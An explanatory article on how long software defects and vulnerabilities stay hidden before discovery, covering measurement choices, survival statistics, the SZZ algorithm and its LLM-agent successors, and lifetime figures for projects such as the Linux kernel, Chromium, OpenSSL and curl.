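# How long software defects and vulnerabilities stay hidden before discovery

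## What it means for a defect to be hidden, and how the time is counted

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in code that can make a program behave wrongly. Programmers and users catch many defects within days because the program crashes or gives a plainly wrong answer. Others remain for years, even in open-source software that anyone can read and that may run on millions of machines. A defect is latent, or hidden, while it is in the code and nobody has both noticed and reported it.

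The length of the latent period matters to anyone who depends on the software, because an attacker may find the defect before the developers do. People also tend to take years of trouble-free use as a sign that code is sound, which is reasonable only if defects usually come to light sooner than that. Published figures for how long defects last range from about a month to most of a decade. Part of that range reflects real differences in how quickly projects find their defects, but much of it comes from what the researchers chose to count.

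### Mistake, defect, failure, vulnerability

Here is a short function, in the programming language C, that handles a user's name:

```c
void store_name(const char *name, size_t length) {
    char buffer[32];
    if (length > 32) return;     /* should be: length >= 32 */
    memcpy(buffer, name, length);
    buffer[length] = '\0';
    /* ... */
}
```

The function sets aside 32 bytes of memory, rejects names that are too long, copies the name and adds a zero byte to mark its end. The programmer's mistake was forgetting that the zero byte needs room too, and the resulting defect is the `>` that should be `>=`. Names of up to 31 characters fit, and the check rejects names of 33 or more. Only a name of exactly 32 characters puts the zero byte one place beyond the buffer, overwriting whatever the program keeps there. If that byte was unused, the user may see nothing. If it held something important,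 the program may crash or produce a wrong result. This visible departure from correct behaviour is a failure, and a tester could try thousands of ordinary names without causing one.

The literature has no settled terms for these steps. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the cause a fault, the wrong internal state an error, and the visible result a failure. In these terms, a fault is dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never reach the outside of the system. Teaching notes from the University of Washington instead use "error" for the human mistake and "fault" for the wrong internal state.

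The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contained a defect of this kind from August 2006 to August 2025. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced it to a missing comparison in code that lists network connections. In one unusual case, the kernel twice marked a record as in use but released it only once, so it never freed the memory. The developer who fixed the defect had to run one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes to make the problem appear.

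A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use to cause harm. If only an administrator can enter names into the function above, the defect is a nuisance. If the names come from a public web form, an attacker can trigger the defect on purpose by sending exactly 32 characters, even though ordinary users almost never do. A vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about is a zero-day.

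Most studies of vulnerabilities count entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that dates from 1999 and whose entries are called CVEs. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project took over numbering its own CVEs, and its team now assigns one to any change that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project then issued about ten times as many CVEs as others had issued for it before. Kernel CVEs from 2025 therefore include a much broader range of defects than those from 2015, and are closer to defects in general.

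Nor does one CVE always mean one mistake. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, give the example of an entry for missing checks in the Bluetooth drivers of several manufacturers. Five separate commits had introduced them over eight years. (A commit is one recorded change to a project's code, with its author and date.)

### The sequence of dates

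An invented vulnerability shows how many different periods a researcher could measure.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Introduction: a commit puts the flaw into the code | March 2015 |
| First private discovery | March 2020 |
| Report to the developers | February 2022 |
| Fix | March 2022 |
| Public disclosure | April 2022 |
| Installation of the fix on the last affected machine | April 2024 |

The flaw was fixed seven years after it was introduced, two years after someone privately discovered it, and one month after it was reported. All three figures are correct, and a headline writer could use any of them as the time the flaw "lasted". The date of private discovery is the hardest to obtain, because someone who finds a flaw and plans to use it has good reason to keep it secret. A project's commit history can therefore show that the flaw existed for seven years, but not that somebody knew about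 it for the last two.

Published studies differ in this way, sometimes while using the same word. Alexopoulos and colleagues define lifetime as the time from the introducing commit to the fixing commit, and they find an average of about four years. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measures the lifetime of a CVE from its first public trace, either its publication or the earliest commit that mentions its number, to the project's last commit that mentions it. The median is 34 days among cases with a fix within a year of publication. The two results do not conflict, because the second measurement starts roughly when the latent period ends.

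The order of events also varies. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) examined 94 CVEs by hand. In six of them, the developers published a fix only after the flaw was public. In another six, the fix came before any report, which suggests that the developers had repaired the flaw silently. The median time to a patch was 9 days, and the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The disclosure figure is far from typical, because the researchers had picked cases with at least a year between the earliest trace of the flaw and its disclosure. In three quarters of the 20,951 CVEs they drew from, that gap was 150 days or less.

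Some researchers use releases instead of commits because nobody can attack code that has not shipped. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measures from the first vulnerable release of a package to the first repaired one, and gives averages between 847 and 1,473 days for different families of packages. This still understates the period of danger because users keep running old versions after the repaired one is out, as *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) points out for cryptographic libraries. Fixes take even longer to reach programs built from other people's packages. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025), a study of Java packages, found that the mean time to a fix rose from 215 days at the top level of a chain of dependent packages to 2,075 days ten levels down.

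*2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), from the code-hosting company GitHub, gives a rough breakdown of the time into consecutive stages: 218 weeks before disclosure, 4.4 weeks to a fix, 10 weeks to alert users and one week to apply the update. The undetected stage makes up over nine tenths of the total. GitHub's analysts warn that they probably overestimate this stage, because the flaw often entered the code later than the date they could establish.

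The date a defect was introduced is hard to determine even with the code's full history. Researchers usually look at the lines that a fix changed and check when those lines first appeared, but the lines may differ in age by years. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) studied Android security patches and found lifetimes of roughly 300 to 800 days when counting from the newest deleted line, and 700 to 2,200 days when counting from the oldest, using the same patches and end dates.

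A flaw can also leave the code and return. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe one that entered the Linux kernel in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it in a cleanup that was not labelled as a security fix. New code brought it back six months after that, and the final repair followed within a month. They count the whole span because people running "stable" versions, which receive only critical repairs, would probably never have received the accidental fix. Fixes also reach the long-maintained older versions of the kernel at different speeds, so one flaw can have several lifetimes, and Przymus and colleagues count each version separately.

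### Right-censoring

Suppose a researcher follows five defects. By the end of the study, developers have fixed three of them, after one, three and four years. The other two are still in the code, one of them two years old and the other six. Averaging only the three fixed defects gives 2.7 years, but this leaves out a defect that has already lasted longer than any of them. Counting the other two as if they ended with the study gives an average of 3.2 years, which is still too low because both will last longer. Statisticians call these two defects right-censored, because the researcher knows when they began but knows only that they will end sometime after the study.

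Chou, Yang and colleagues (2001), in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, compare the problem to a medical study in which some patients are still alive when the study closes. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each time *t*ₖ when a fix occurs, it takes the number of fixes, *d*ₖ, and the number of defects still under observation just before, *n*ₖ, and multiplies together the shares that survived:

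S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ), over all *t*ₖ ≤ *t*

Of the five defects, 4/5, or 0.80, survive beyond one year. The two-year-old defect then leaves the calculation without counting as fixed. Three defects remain at year three and developers fix one, which gives 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53. At year four they fix one of the remaining two, which gives 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27. The median survival time, which *Original Sin of npm* (2026) defines as the point where this curve first drops to 50 per cent, is four years. Using only the fixed defects would have given a median of three years.

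Chou and colleagues observed the whole life of 423 errors across 21 versions of Linux, and another 363 were still present in the last version. They could count the 363 because an automatic checker had found them, whether or not any kernel developer had noticed. An ordinary commit history records a defect only when somebody fixes it, so undiscovered defects are missing from the data and the Kaplan–Meier estimator cannot correct for them. Studies of CVEs that do apply the estimator mostly follow flaws that people already know about but have not yet repaired.

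### Year introduced and year fixed

The missing defects can create false trends. A hypothetical project starts in 2010 and gains two defects every year. Its developers always fix one after one year and the other after nine, so the time defects take to be fixed never changes. A researcher collects all the fixes made up to the end of 2020.

| Grouping | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| By year introduced | 2010: lifetimes 1 and 9, average 5 years | 2015: lifetime 1, average 1 year |
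| By year fixed | 2015: lifetime 1, average 1 year | 2020: lifetimes 1 and 9, average 5 years |

Defects seem to last a fifth as long as they used to when they are grouped by the year they were introduced, because the slow defect introduced in 2015 will not be found until 2024. Grouping them by the year they were fixed makes them seem to last five times longer than they used to, because the project was too young in 2015 to contain a nine-year-old defect.

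Both patterns occur in real data. Qu groups kernel defects by year of introduction and finds that those from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, while those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues group vulnerabilities in 11 projects by year of fix and find that the average lifetime rises by about 43 days a year. Comparing these two results does not show whether software is improving.

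Qu recognises this problem and prefers to measure the share of defects found within one year, which rises from 0 per cent for 2010 to 69 per cent for 2022. This measure is fairer but still has the same problem, because the 69 per cent is a share of only those 2022 defects fixed by January 2026, and any found later will lower it. The 0 per cent is also hard to believe. Qu's data include only fixes labelled with the commit at fault, about 28 per cent of all fixes, and quick fixes from around 2010 probably lack that label more often than later ones.

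### The exponential distribution

If every remaining defect has the same chance of discovery each month, however long it has been there, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, as in radioactive decay. With a mean lifetime *m*, the share still undiscovered after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*m*). The half-life, the time by which half the defects have been found, is *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69 *m*. With a mean of four years, half the defects are found within 2.8 years, three quarters within 5.5, and about 8 per cent remain after ten. The mean is longer than the half-life because a few very long lifetimes raise it, and 63 per cent of defects are found before the mean lifetime has passed.

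Under this distribution, a defect's age does not affect how much longer it is expected to stay hidden. The expected remaining time is four years, whether the defect was introduced yesterday or ten years ago.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the exponential fits their vulnerabilities well, with a mean of 1,501 days and a half-life of 1,041 days. The fit holds up to about 5,000 days and then fails, as it must, since no flaw can be older than the code around it. The exponential fits Qu's kernel defects less well. Their mean is 2.1 years, which would imply a median of about 1.5 years, but the actual median is 0.7. Also, 4.2 per cent of them lasted more than ten years, where the exponential predicts under 1 per cent. One would expect this from a mixture of many defects that are easy to find and a few that are hard to find. In such a mixture, a defect's age does help predict how much longer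 it will stay hidden, because one that has lasted ten years is probably hard to find and has longer than average still to go.

### Only defects that someone found have a lifetime

A half-life of 1,041 days describes only the vulnerabilities that people eventually found, not all those in the program. Suppose a program contains 100 defects and its developers have found 60 of them, after four years on average. The recorded average is four years whether the other 40 would be found next year, in thirty years or never. Defects that disappear unnoticed when someone rewrites the code also have no recorded lifetime. The automatic checker that Chou and colleagues used partly avoids this problem because it lists errors that no developer has reported, but it could detect only breaches of the twelve rules they had written for it.

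## Finding when a bug was introduced: the SZZ algorithm

To measure a defect's lifetime from commit to commit, a researcher has to know which commit introduced it. The fixing commit is fairly easy to find, because developers usually describe it as a fix. The introducing commit has no such label, because its author did not notice the mistake. Researchers usually trace it with SZZ, an algorithm named after the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), who published it in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* They were studying which changes cause problems later, not how long defects last. In the two projects they examined, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser project Mozilla, Friday was the riskiest day to make a change.

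### From a bug report to a list of candidates

The algorithm starts with a resolved bug report and looks for the commit that fixed the bug. Developers often put the report's number in the commit message, so the program searches the messages for numbers. Some numbers have nothing to do with bugs, such as the year in "Updated copyrights to 2004", so Śliwerski and colleagues scored each possible link. A link could get up to two points for wording, for instance if "bug" came before the number or the message contained "fixed". It could get up to four more for agreement with the report, for instance if the message repeated the report's title or the commit's author was the person assigned to the bug. They kept links with at least two points for agreement, or with one for agreement and at least one for wording. Even before dropping the weak links, they could connect only 47 per cent of the fixed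 bugs in Eclipse and 55 per cent in Mozilla to a commit, and the analysis leaves out the rest.

The next two steps use version control, the software that stores a project's commits. SZZ first lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted. Then, in the version just before the fix, it finds the last commit that touched each of those lines. In Git, the system most projects now use, the command for finding these commits is `git blame`. They are the candidates for having introduced the bug.

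Finally, SZZ discards candidate commits made after the bug report, since they cannot have caused the bug. It makes an exception for commits that were earlier attempts at a fix or are plausible causes of some other bug.

### A ten-line example

An invented shop takes 5 euros off any order of 50 euros or more. This is its pricing code just before a fix in September 2021, with the last commit to touch each line:

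```
 1  C  Mar 2021  # Price in cents, after discounts
 2  A  Jan 2018  def price(order):
 3  A  Jan 2018      total = 0
 4  A  Jan 2018      for item in order.items:
 5  A  Jan 2018          total += item.price
 6  B  May 2019      if total > 5000:
 7  B  May 2019          total -= 500
 8  D  Jul 2021      if order.member:
 9  D  Jul 2021          total = total * 0.9
10  A  Jan 2018      return total
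```

In June 2021 a customer reported, as bug 311, that an order of exactly 50 euros got no discount. The developer who fixed it wrote "Fix bug 311" in the commit message and changed `>` to `>=` on line 6. The same commit also reworded the comment on line 1 and rounded the result on line 9.

The message links the commit to the report. The fix changed lines 1, 6 and 9, which gives C, B and D as candidates. D dates from July, a month after the report, so SZZ discards it and returns B and C. B is correct, and C is a false alarm. The defect lasted 28 months measured from B and six months measured from C.

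Researchers score such results by precision (the share of returned commits that are correct) and recall (the share of correct commits that the algorithm returned). Here precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which comes to 0.67.

### How it fails, and the variants meant to repair it

Commit C is a false alarm because rewording a comment cannot break a program. A layout change can distort the results more. If somebody had re-indented line 6 in 2020, `git blame` would list the re-indentation as the last change to that line, and B would be missing from the results. Annotation-graph SZZ (AG-SZZ) ignores changes to comments, blank lines and layout, and follows each line back through earlier versions. Meta-change-aware SZZ (MA-SZZ) also skips commits that do not alter the source code, such as a merge of two branches or a change to a file's permissions.

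Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does, causes the same problem on a larger scale. A developer who renames `total` to `amount` changes six of the ten lines, and all six then have the date of the renaming. Refactoring-aware SZZ (RA-SZZ) uses a separate tool to recognise such changes, but only in Java. All these errors tend to make a defect look younger than it is, so studies that use the original algorithm tend to report lifetimes that are too short.

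A lifetime needs a single starting date, but the original algorithm returns every candidate when several remain. R-SZZ picks the most recent candidate and L-SZZ the one that changed the most lines. V-SZZ, a variant for vulnerabilities, follows each line back to the earliest commit that modified it. Risse and Böhme (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that its designers had observed that vulnerabilities often date from early versions of the code. V-SZZ picks the wrong commit when a later change broke code that was originally correct. If line 6 had used `>=` in A and B had changed it to `>`, V-SZZ would return A. The choice between recent and early candidates is why the same Android patches gave two very different ranges of lifetimes. Alexopoulos and colleagues avoid this choice by averaging the candidates' dates.

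Fixes bundled with other work are harder to deal with. The rounding on line 9 had nothing to do with bug 311, and only the date of the report ruled D out. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes a fix to a small game in which two added lines made the actual repair by supplying a missing `else` branch. The fix also deleted two unrelated lines, and these were the only ones SZZ could trace. None of the variants above addresses this directly. Neural-SZZ, a later tool, uses a neural network to rank the deleted lines by relevance to the defect and traces only the top-ranked ones.

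SZZ cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, because new lines have no earlier history. For example, if a program crashes because it never checks for an empty value, the fix may only add that check. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* that SZZ had nothing to trace in 17.47 per cent of the Linux kernel's fixes. This is a problem for security research because missing checks are a common cause of vulnerabilities. A variant called A-SZZ traces the history of the whole block of code around the new line. It finds more of the right commits but can also return many wrong ones.

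The last kind of failure occurs when correct code becomes faulty because something else changed. For example, a developer might rename a function and forget to update a call to it. The fix corrects the call, but the renaming introduced the bug, perhaps in a different file. Risse and Böhme found that in between 5.5 and 13.2 per cent of the cases in their data sets, the introducing commit changed none of the files in the fix. Tracing the same lines further back helps little in such cases. When Lyu and colleagues searched the entire history of every line that a fix had changed, they found the introducing commit for only 17.7 per cent of the failures that had any lines to trace.

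Some of these cases have two reasonable answers. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, describe four bugs where one commit added flawed code that did no harm at first, and a later commit began using the code in a way that exposed the flaw. When they ran each program with the same input at several points in its history, it worked before the later commit, failed after it, and worked again after the fix. The earlier commit is the right starting point for measuring how long a mistake can sit unnoticed in the code, and the later one for measuring how long users were exposed. The two starting dates can be years apart, as they are for a flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

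### Tests against commits that developers named

Śliwerski and colleagues did not test how often their algorithm was right. Most later variants were tested only by their own designers, who checked samples by hand in code they did not know well. Rosa and colleagues looked for better evidence in commit messages such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d", where the person who fixed the defect names the commit that introduced it. Their filters on message wording selected 3,585 of 19.6 million GitHub commits. Two people read each one, and the team kept the 1,930 on which both agreed. Of these, 1,115 involved the eight programming languages their tools could handle.

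These are the results without the filter on report dates. Only about one in nine fixes had a report with a usable date.

| Variant | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| L-SZZ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| R-SZZ | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| RA-SZZ, improved version (80 Java fixes only) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

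About three in five of the commits the original algorithm returned were wrong, and it missed about three in ten of the right ones. The refinements changed these error rates little. R-SZZ did best, partly because it returns only one commit where others return several, and most defects were introduced by a single commit each. No variant found the right commit for 311 of the 1,115 fixes.

R-SZZ's lead did not carry over to the Linux kernel. On 200 kernel fixes, Risse and Böhme measured an F1 of 0.54 for the original algorithm, 0.49 for V-SZZ and 0.47 for R-SZZ. The comparison is a little unfair to V-SZZ, which was made for vulnerabilities, because the sample contained defects of all kinds.

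These scores don't measure how accurate a lifetime estimate is, because they treat a wrong commit that is off by a day the same as one that is off by ten years. A study could pick many wrong commits and still get an accurate average lifetime if the errors were small or cancelled out. Fewer errors could also make the average inaccurate if they were all in the same direction.

### Language models

Developers looking for the source of a bug go beyond the lines that the fix changed. They read commit messages, search for function names and try to understand what went wrong. Since 2025, researchers have used large language models to do some of this work. In *LLM4SZZ* (2025), the model either picks out the faulty statements to trace or judges a set of candidate commits, given more of the surrounding code. The system found introducing commits that the older methods had missed, which made up 7.8,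 7.4 and 2.5 per cent of the total in three test sets. On the 200 kernel fixes, its F1 was 0.64, ten points above the original algorithm's.

The systems of 2026 are agents, in which the model runs its own searches and selects what to look at next. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model five search tools and up to 15 rounds to use them. Its F1 was up to 27.2 per cent higher than LLM4SZZ's. The biggest gains came where `git blame` is least useful. Recall rose by up to 60 per cent for fixes that only add lines, and by up to 300 per cent where the introducing commit was in another file, although older methods had found very few of the commits in that second group.

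Risse and Böhme gave Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, every earlier commit to the files in the fix and asked it to choose the one that introduced the bug. The F1 on the kernel fixes rose to 0.81. The agent searched for short pieces of text instead of reading everything. These were typically about 21 characters long, such as a function name mentioned in the fix. For one fix that only added a check for an empty value, searching for the function's name led the agent directly to the commit that had introduced the function. A better model alone does not explain the gain, because LLM4SZZ scored only 0.65 when Risse and Böhme ran it with the same model.

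A model's training data could include the kernel's public history, so the model may have memorized the answers. To test this, Risse and Böhme took 100 kernel fixes made after their model's training data ended. The agent scored 0.82, and the best combination of agent and model reached 0.86, which largely rules out memorized answers. The commits that introduced the bugs could still have been in the training data, so the method may do less well on a private project outside that data.

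Kondo and colleagues let the agent search the whole repository, without a list of candidates. They tested it on 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' collection. Earlier tests had hidden only the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug, but 32 of the 79 fix messages also revealed its author, date, subject or a linked discussion. Kondo and colleagues removed these clues too, and the agent scored 0.771, compared with 0.392 for the original SZZ.

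They then examined the 22 cases in which the agent had disagreed with the developer at least once. The agent was wrong in six and the developer in seven, including one where the developer had attributed an Android bug to a change in the iOS code. In the other nine, both answers were defensible or the developer's was incomplete. After correcting four labels and dropping 12 cases, Kondo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.938. That figure is probably too high, because they looked for alternative commits only where the agent had disagreed with the label, and the cases they dropped included the most ambiguous ones. The more useful result is that for about a fifth of these bugs, even the developer who fixed the bug had not supplied a single correct starting point.

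Real histories also mix several difficulties in one case, which makes it hard to tell why a tool failed. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 279 artificial histories with known answers and compares each tool with 26 naive strategies, such as always choosing the second commit. Artificial histories can isolate a weakness, but they cannot show how often it matters in real projects.

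### The "Fixes:" tag in Linux

Linux kernel developers often record the introducing commit themselves. When they fix a defect, they add a line to the commit message that begins with "Fixes:" and gives the identifier and title of the commit at fault. For example, the fix for the 19-year-old defect in the kernel's list of network connections has a tag that begins `Fixes: d205dc40798d`. According to Lyu and colleagues, this became standard practice in October 2013, and the kernel's history held 76,046 pairs of fixing and introducing commits by version 6.1. Keller (2014) submitted a patch in February 2014 to explain the new tag in the instructions for contributors.

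The tag helps reviewers understand a fix and helps maintainers of older kernel versions see which versions need it. It also gives researchers the judgement of someone who has just worked on the defect, so they don't have to guess from the changed lines. It covers fixes that only add lines, and mistakes made in a different file from the fix.

The tag's accuracy depends on how the developer identified the commit. Keller mentions `git bisect`, which finds the commit at which a program began to fail. The developer tests a version halfway through the history, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats this until one commit is left. If a later commit made an old flaw harmful, bisecting finds the later commit, while someone reading the code might name the earlier one. A developer who fills in the tag from `git blame` can make the same mistakes as SZZ. Some developers also misuse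 the tag. Kicinski (2025) proposed changing "issue" to "bug" in the instructions because people kept adding the tag to purely stylistic changes, to point to the commit that had added the ugly code.

Most fixes have no tag, and Qu suspects the defects that developers document well are the more serious ones. Qu also counts from the date the author wrote each commit, which may differ from the date it entered the kernel.

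The starting date of the convention explains why Qu's data contain no defects from 2010 that were found within a year. Any such defect was fixed by the end of 2011, before developers regularly used the tag, so it is almost certain to be missing. The average lifetime for that group is also too high, because most of its defects had to survive until late 2013 to be counted.

Tags also cannot identify commits made before April 2005, when the kernel's Git history begins. The longest lifetime in Qu's data is 20.7 years, for a memory error in the code that controls network cards. That dates the error to the first weeks of the Git history, so it was probably already there when the history began.

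## Lifetimes measured in open-source projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated when each vulnerability was introduced instead of identifying the exact commit, because dating errors can cancel out in an average. They then measured the error in such estimates using vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced.

### Estimating a date

Like SZZ, the method starts from the fix and uses `git blame` to find earlier commits. It traces every line the fix deleted. For most added code, it also traces the lines directly above and below, so it can handle many fixes that only add lines. It ignores tests, comments, blank lines and anything not written in C or C++.

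This usually produces several commits, some of them for more than one line. If commit *i* has the date *d*ᵢ and comes up *b*ᵢ times, the estimated date of introduction is the weighted average

*d* = Σ *b*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *b*ᵢ

Suppose a fix from January 2022 traces back to four lines, three last changed by a commit from January 2012 and one by a commit from January 2020. The estimated date of the flaw is (3 × 2012 + 2020) / 4 = 2014, which gives a lifetime of eight years. Neither commit dates from 2014, so the estimate must be wrong for this flaw.

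Earlier researchers used simpler rules. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) used the most recent candidate commit to get a cautious minimum, which would be two years here. Even so, a third of the security flaws in the study, which covered 682 projects, had entered the code more than three years before the fix. VCCFinder, a tool that Perl and colleagues published in 2015 to flag risky commits, picks the commit that comes up most often, which would give ten years.

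Alexopoulos and colleagues tried all three rules on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins. Of these, 885 were in the Linux kernel, 226 in the browser Chromium and 60 in the Apache web server. The vulnerabilities' true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days.

| Rule | Mean error (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent commit (Li and Paxson) | −347 | 994 |
| Most frequent commit (VCCFinder) | +129 | 1,058 |
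| Weighted average | +117 | 933 |

Li and Paxson's rule does give a minimum on average, but one that is more than a quarter too low. VCCFinder found the right commit only about 40 per cent of the time in the new test, although its designers had checked 96 of its answers by hand and judged 96 per cent of them correct. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of tracing a flaw's origin by hand. Still, VCCFinder's average date was nearly as good as theirs.

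The standard deviation is 933 days, so the estimate for a single flaw can easily be off by two years, but the margin of error for an average shrinks with the square root of the number of flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the margin at 95 per cent confidence at ±395 days for 20 flaws, ±250 for 50 and ±176 for 100. They report no averages for groups smaller than 20.

The margins assume that the errors average out to zero, but in the test they averaged +163 days in the kernel, +22 in Apache and −38 in Chromium. A larger sample would not remove this bias. The study had no flaws of known origin to test in its other eight projects, so a difference of a few months between two of them means little. Adding a fixed correction to the minimum would not have worked better than the weighted average. In Chromium, a correction fitted to fixes from before 2014 left the estimated lifetimes for later fixes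 229 days too short on average, while the weighted average left them 34 days too short.

### Results for eleven projects

The full study covers 11 projects, written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 CVEs. The researchers could link 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 CVEs to a fix, but only about a third of the Linux kernel's. They used the known dates where they had them and the formula for the rest.

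| Project | What it is | CVEs with a known fix | Mean (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser | 1,580 | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg | Video software | 277 | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,498 | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Kernel | 1,473 | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| QEMU | Machine emulator | 213 | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | Network analyser | 314 | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 132 | 1,900 | 1,576 |
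| PostgreSQL | Database | 76 | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 144 | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | Programming language | 281 | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| tcpdump | Network capture tool | 115 | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All CVEs | | 5,914 | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The average lifetime in tcpdump is four times that in Chromium, and the difference of more than six years is far too large to come from the dating method. The overall average of about four years mostly reflects Linux, Firefox and Chromium, which account for over three quarters of the flaws. If every project is weighted equally, the average rises to 1,943 days, or 5.3 years.

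The kernel's average is less certain than its large sample suggests. The 885 kernel flaws of known origin lasted 1,331 days on average, compared with 1,733 for the whole kernel sample, so the flaws dated by the formula must average well over 2,000 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded flaws traced to the first commit in the kernel's Git history from the known group because their true starting dates were unknown. This removed some of the oldest flaws, which explains part of the gap. The formula also tends to overestimate lifetimes in the kernel, which could account for some of the rest.

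The pooled lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution. Developers had fixed 10 per cent of the flaws within 188 days and 90 per cent within 3,520 days, and the curve predicts 11.7 and 90.4 per cent. The exponential also fitted better than the power-law and lognormal curves the researchers tried. It implies that 48 per cent of vulnerabilities last more than three years. Li and Paxson, who used a cautious rule and a much broader set of projects, found that a third did.

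The figures reported by Alexopoulos and colleagues make it doubtful that an exponential distribution fits single projects well, although they consider the fit satisfactory. In an exponential distribution, the median is 0.69 times the mean. The ratio is 0.72 in the pooled data but higher in every individual project, ranging from 0.77 for Chromium to 0.96 for OpenSSL and exceeding 1 for tcpdump. Lifetimes within a project therefore seem to cluster more closely than an exponential distribution allows. The dating formula may cause some of this clustering, since averaging several dates tends to remove extremes. Pooling projects with short and long lifetimes widens the spread again, which could make the overall fit look better than the fit in any one project.

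The pooled curve is good evidence for how many flaws last three or ten years across these projects, but weaker evidence that an old flaw in OpenSSL has the same expected time left before discovery as a new one, as a true exponential would imply.

### Older flaws in older code

The average lifetime rose by 43 days a year, with a clear increase in Chromium, Linux and Apache. QEMU, OpenSSL, PHP and PostgreSQL also show an increase, but with less data, and the other four projects show no particular trend. The dating formula did not create the rise. For kernel flaws of known origin, true lifetimes grew by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020, close to the formula's estimate of 163.

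Some increase in lifetimes is inevitable when flaws are grouped by the year they were fixed, but the increase could also be a sign of progress. In 2010, a kernel developer suggested that his colleagues were fixing security problems faster than they were creating them, which would leave mostly old ones to find. Alternatively, developers may be adding flaws as fast as ever while the undiscovered ones age with the code.

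Alexopoulos and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. They argue that if new flaws were becoming scarce, the shape of the distribution would change, but it stayed exponential while its mean grew. But they compared all fixes up to 2013 with all fixes up to 2015, 2017 and 2020. Each group contains the earlier ones, so a recent fall in new flaws would be hard to see.

The study also measured the age of the code. For each year, it took each project as it stood on 1 July and averaged the time since each line had last changed. In Chromium, Linux and Apache, both the code and the fixed vulnerabilities grew older over time, while in Firefox both became slightly younger. In all four projects, the vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code.

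If flaws were spread evenly through the code and people were equally likely to find any of them, newly found flaws would on average be as old as the code. Since the flaws are younger, either old code has fewer of them per line or people search it less. In Chromium, the gap between the age of the flaws and the age of the code has widened. Alexopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the oldest code has matured, meaning people have stopped finding vulnerabilities in it. They doubt that people search old code and very old code very differently, but they did not measure where people look. If they are wrong, the oldest code could still hold many flaws.

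The connection with code age also makes lifetimes a poor basis for ranking projects. A program whose code rarely changes can have old flaws simply because most of its code is old. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest comparing projects by the difference or ratio between the age of their flaws and the age of their code, though they present this as an idea to test.

### curl: a project that dates every flaw by hand

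curl is a tool and library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated 30 billion installations. It provides a useful check because its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, searches the history for the exact commit behind every confirmed vulnerability. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024), he reports a median lifetime of 2,583 days, a little over seven years, for 161 vulnerabilities. This is close to the formula's median for OpenSSL, so such long lifetimes are not just a product of automatic dating.

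Dating by hand can also go wrong. The same post announced a record for a flaw that supposedly lasted 9,039 days. In a later correction to *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, Stenberg explains that further bisecting traced the flaw to a much more recent commit, so it was no longer the oldest. An error like this can easily create a false record, though it hardly changes the median of 161 lifetimes.

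By July 2025, the median lifetime of curl vulnerabilities had fallen to about six years, and the mean was about eight, according to *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025). Stenberg thought it was too early to call this a trend. The list had grown to only 167 vulnerabilities, so a few new entries could move the median by months.

The number of reports then rose sharply as more people searched the code with AI models. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (2026), Stenberg expected the first half of 2026 to bring more published CVEs than the previous three years combined. By November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

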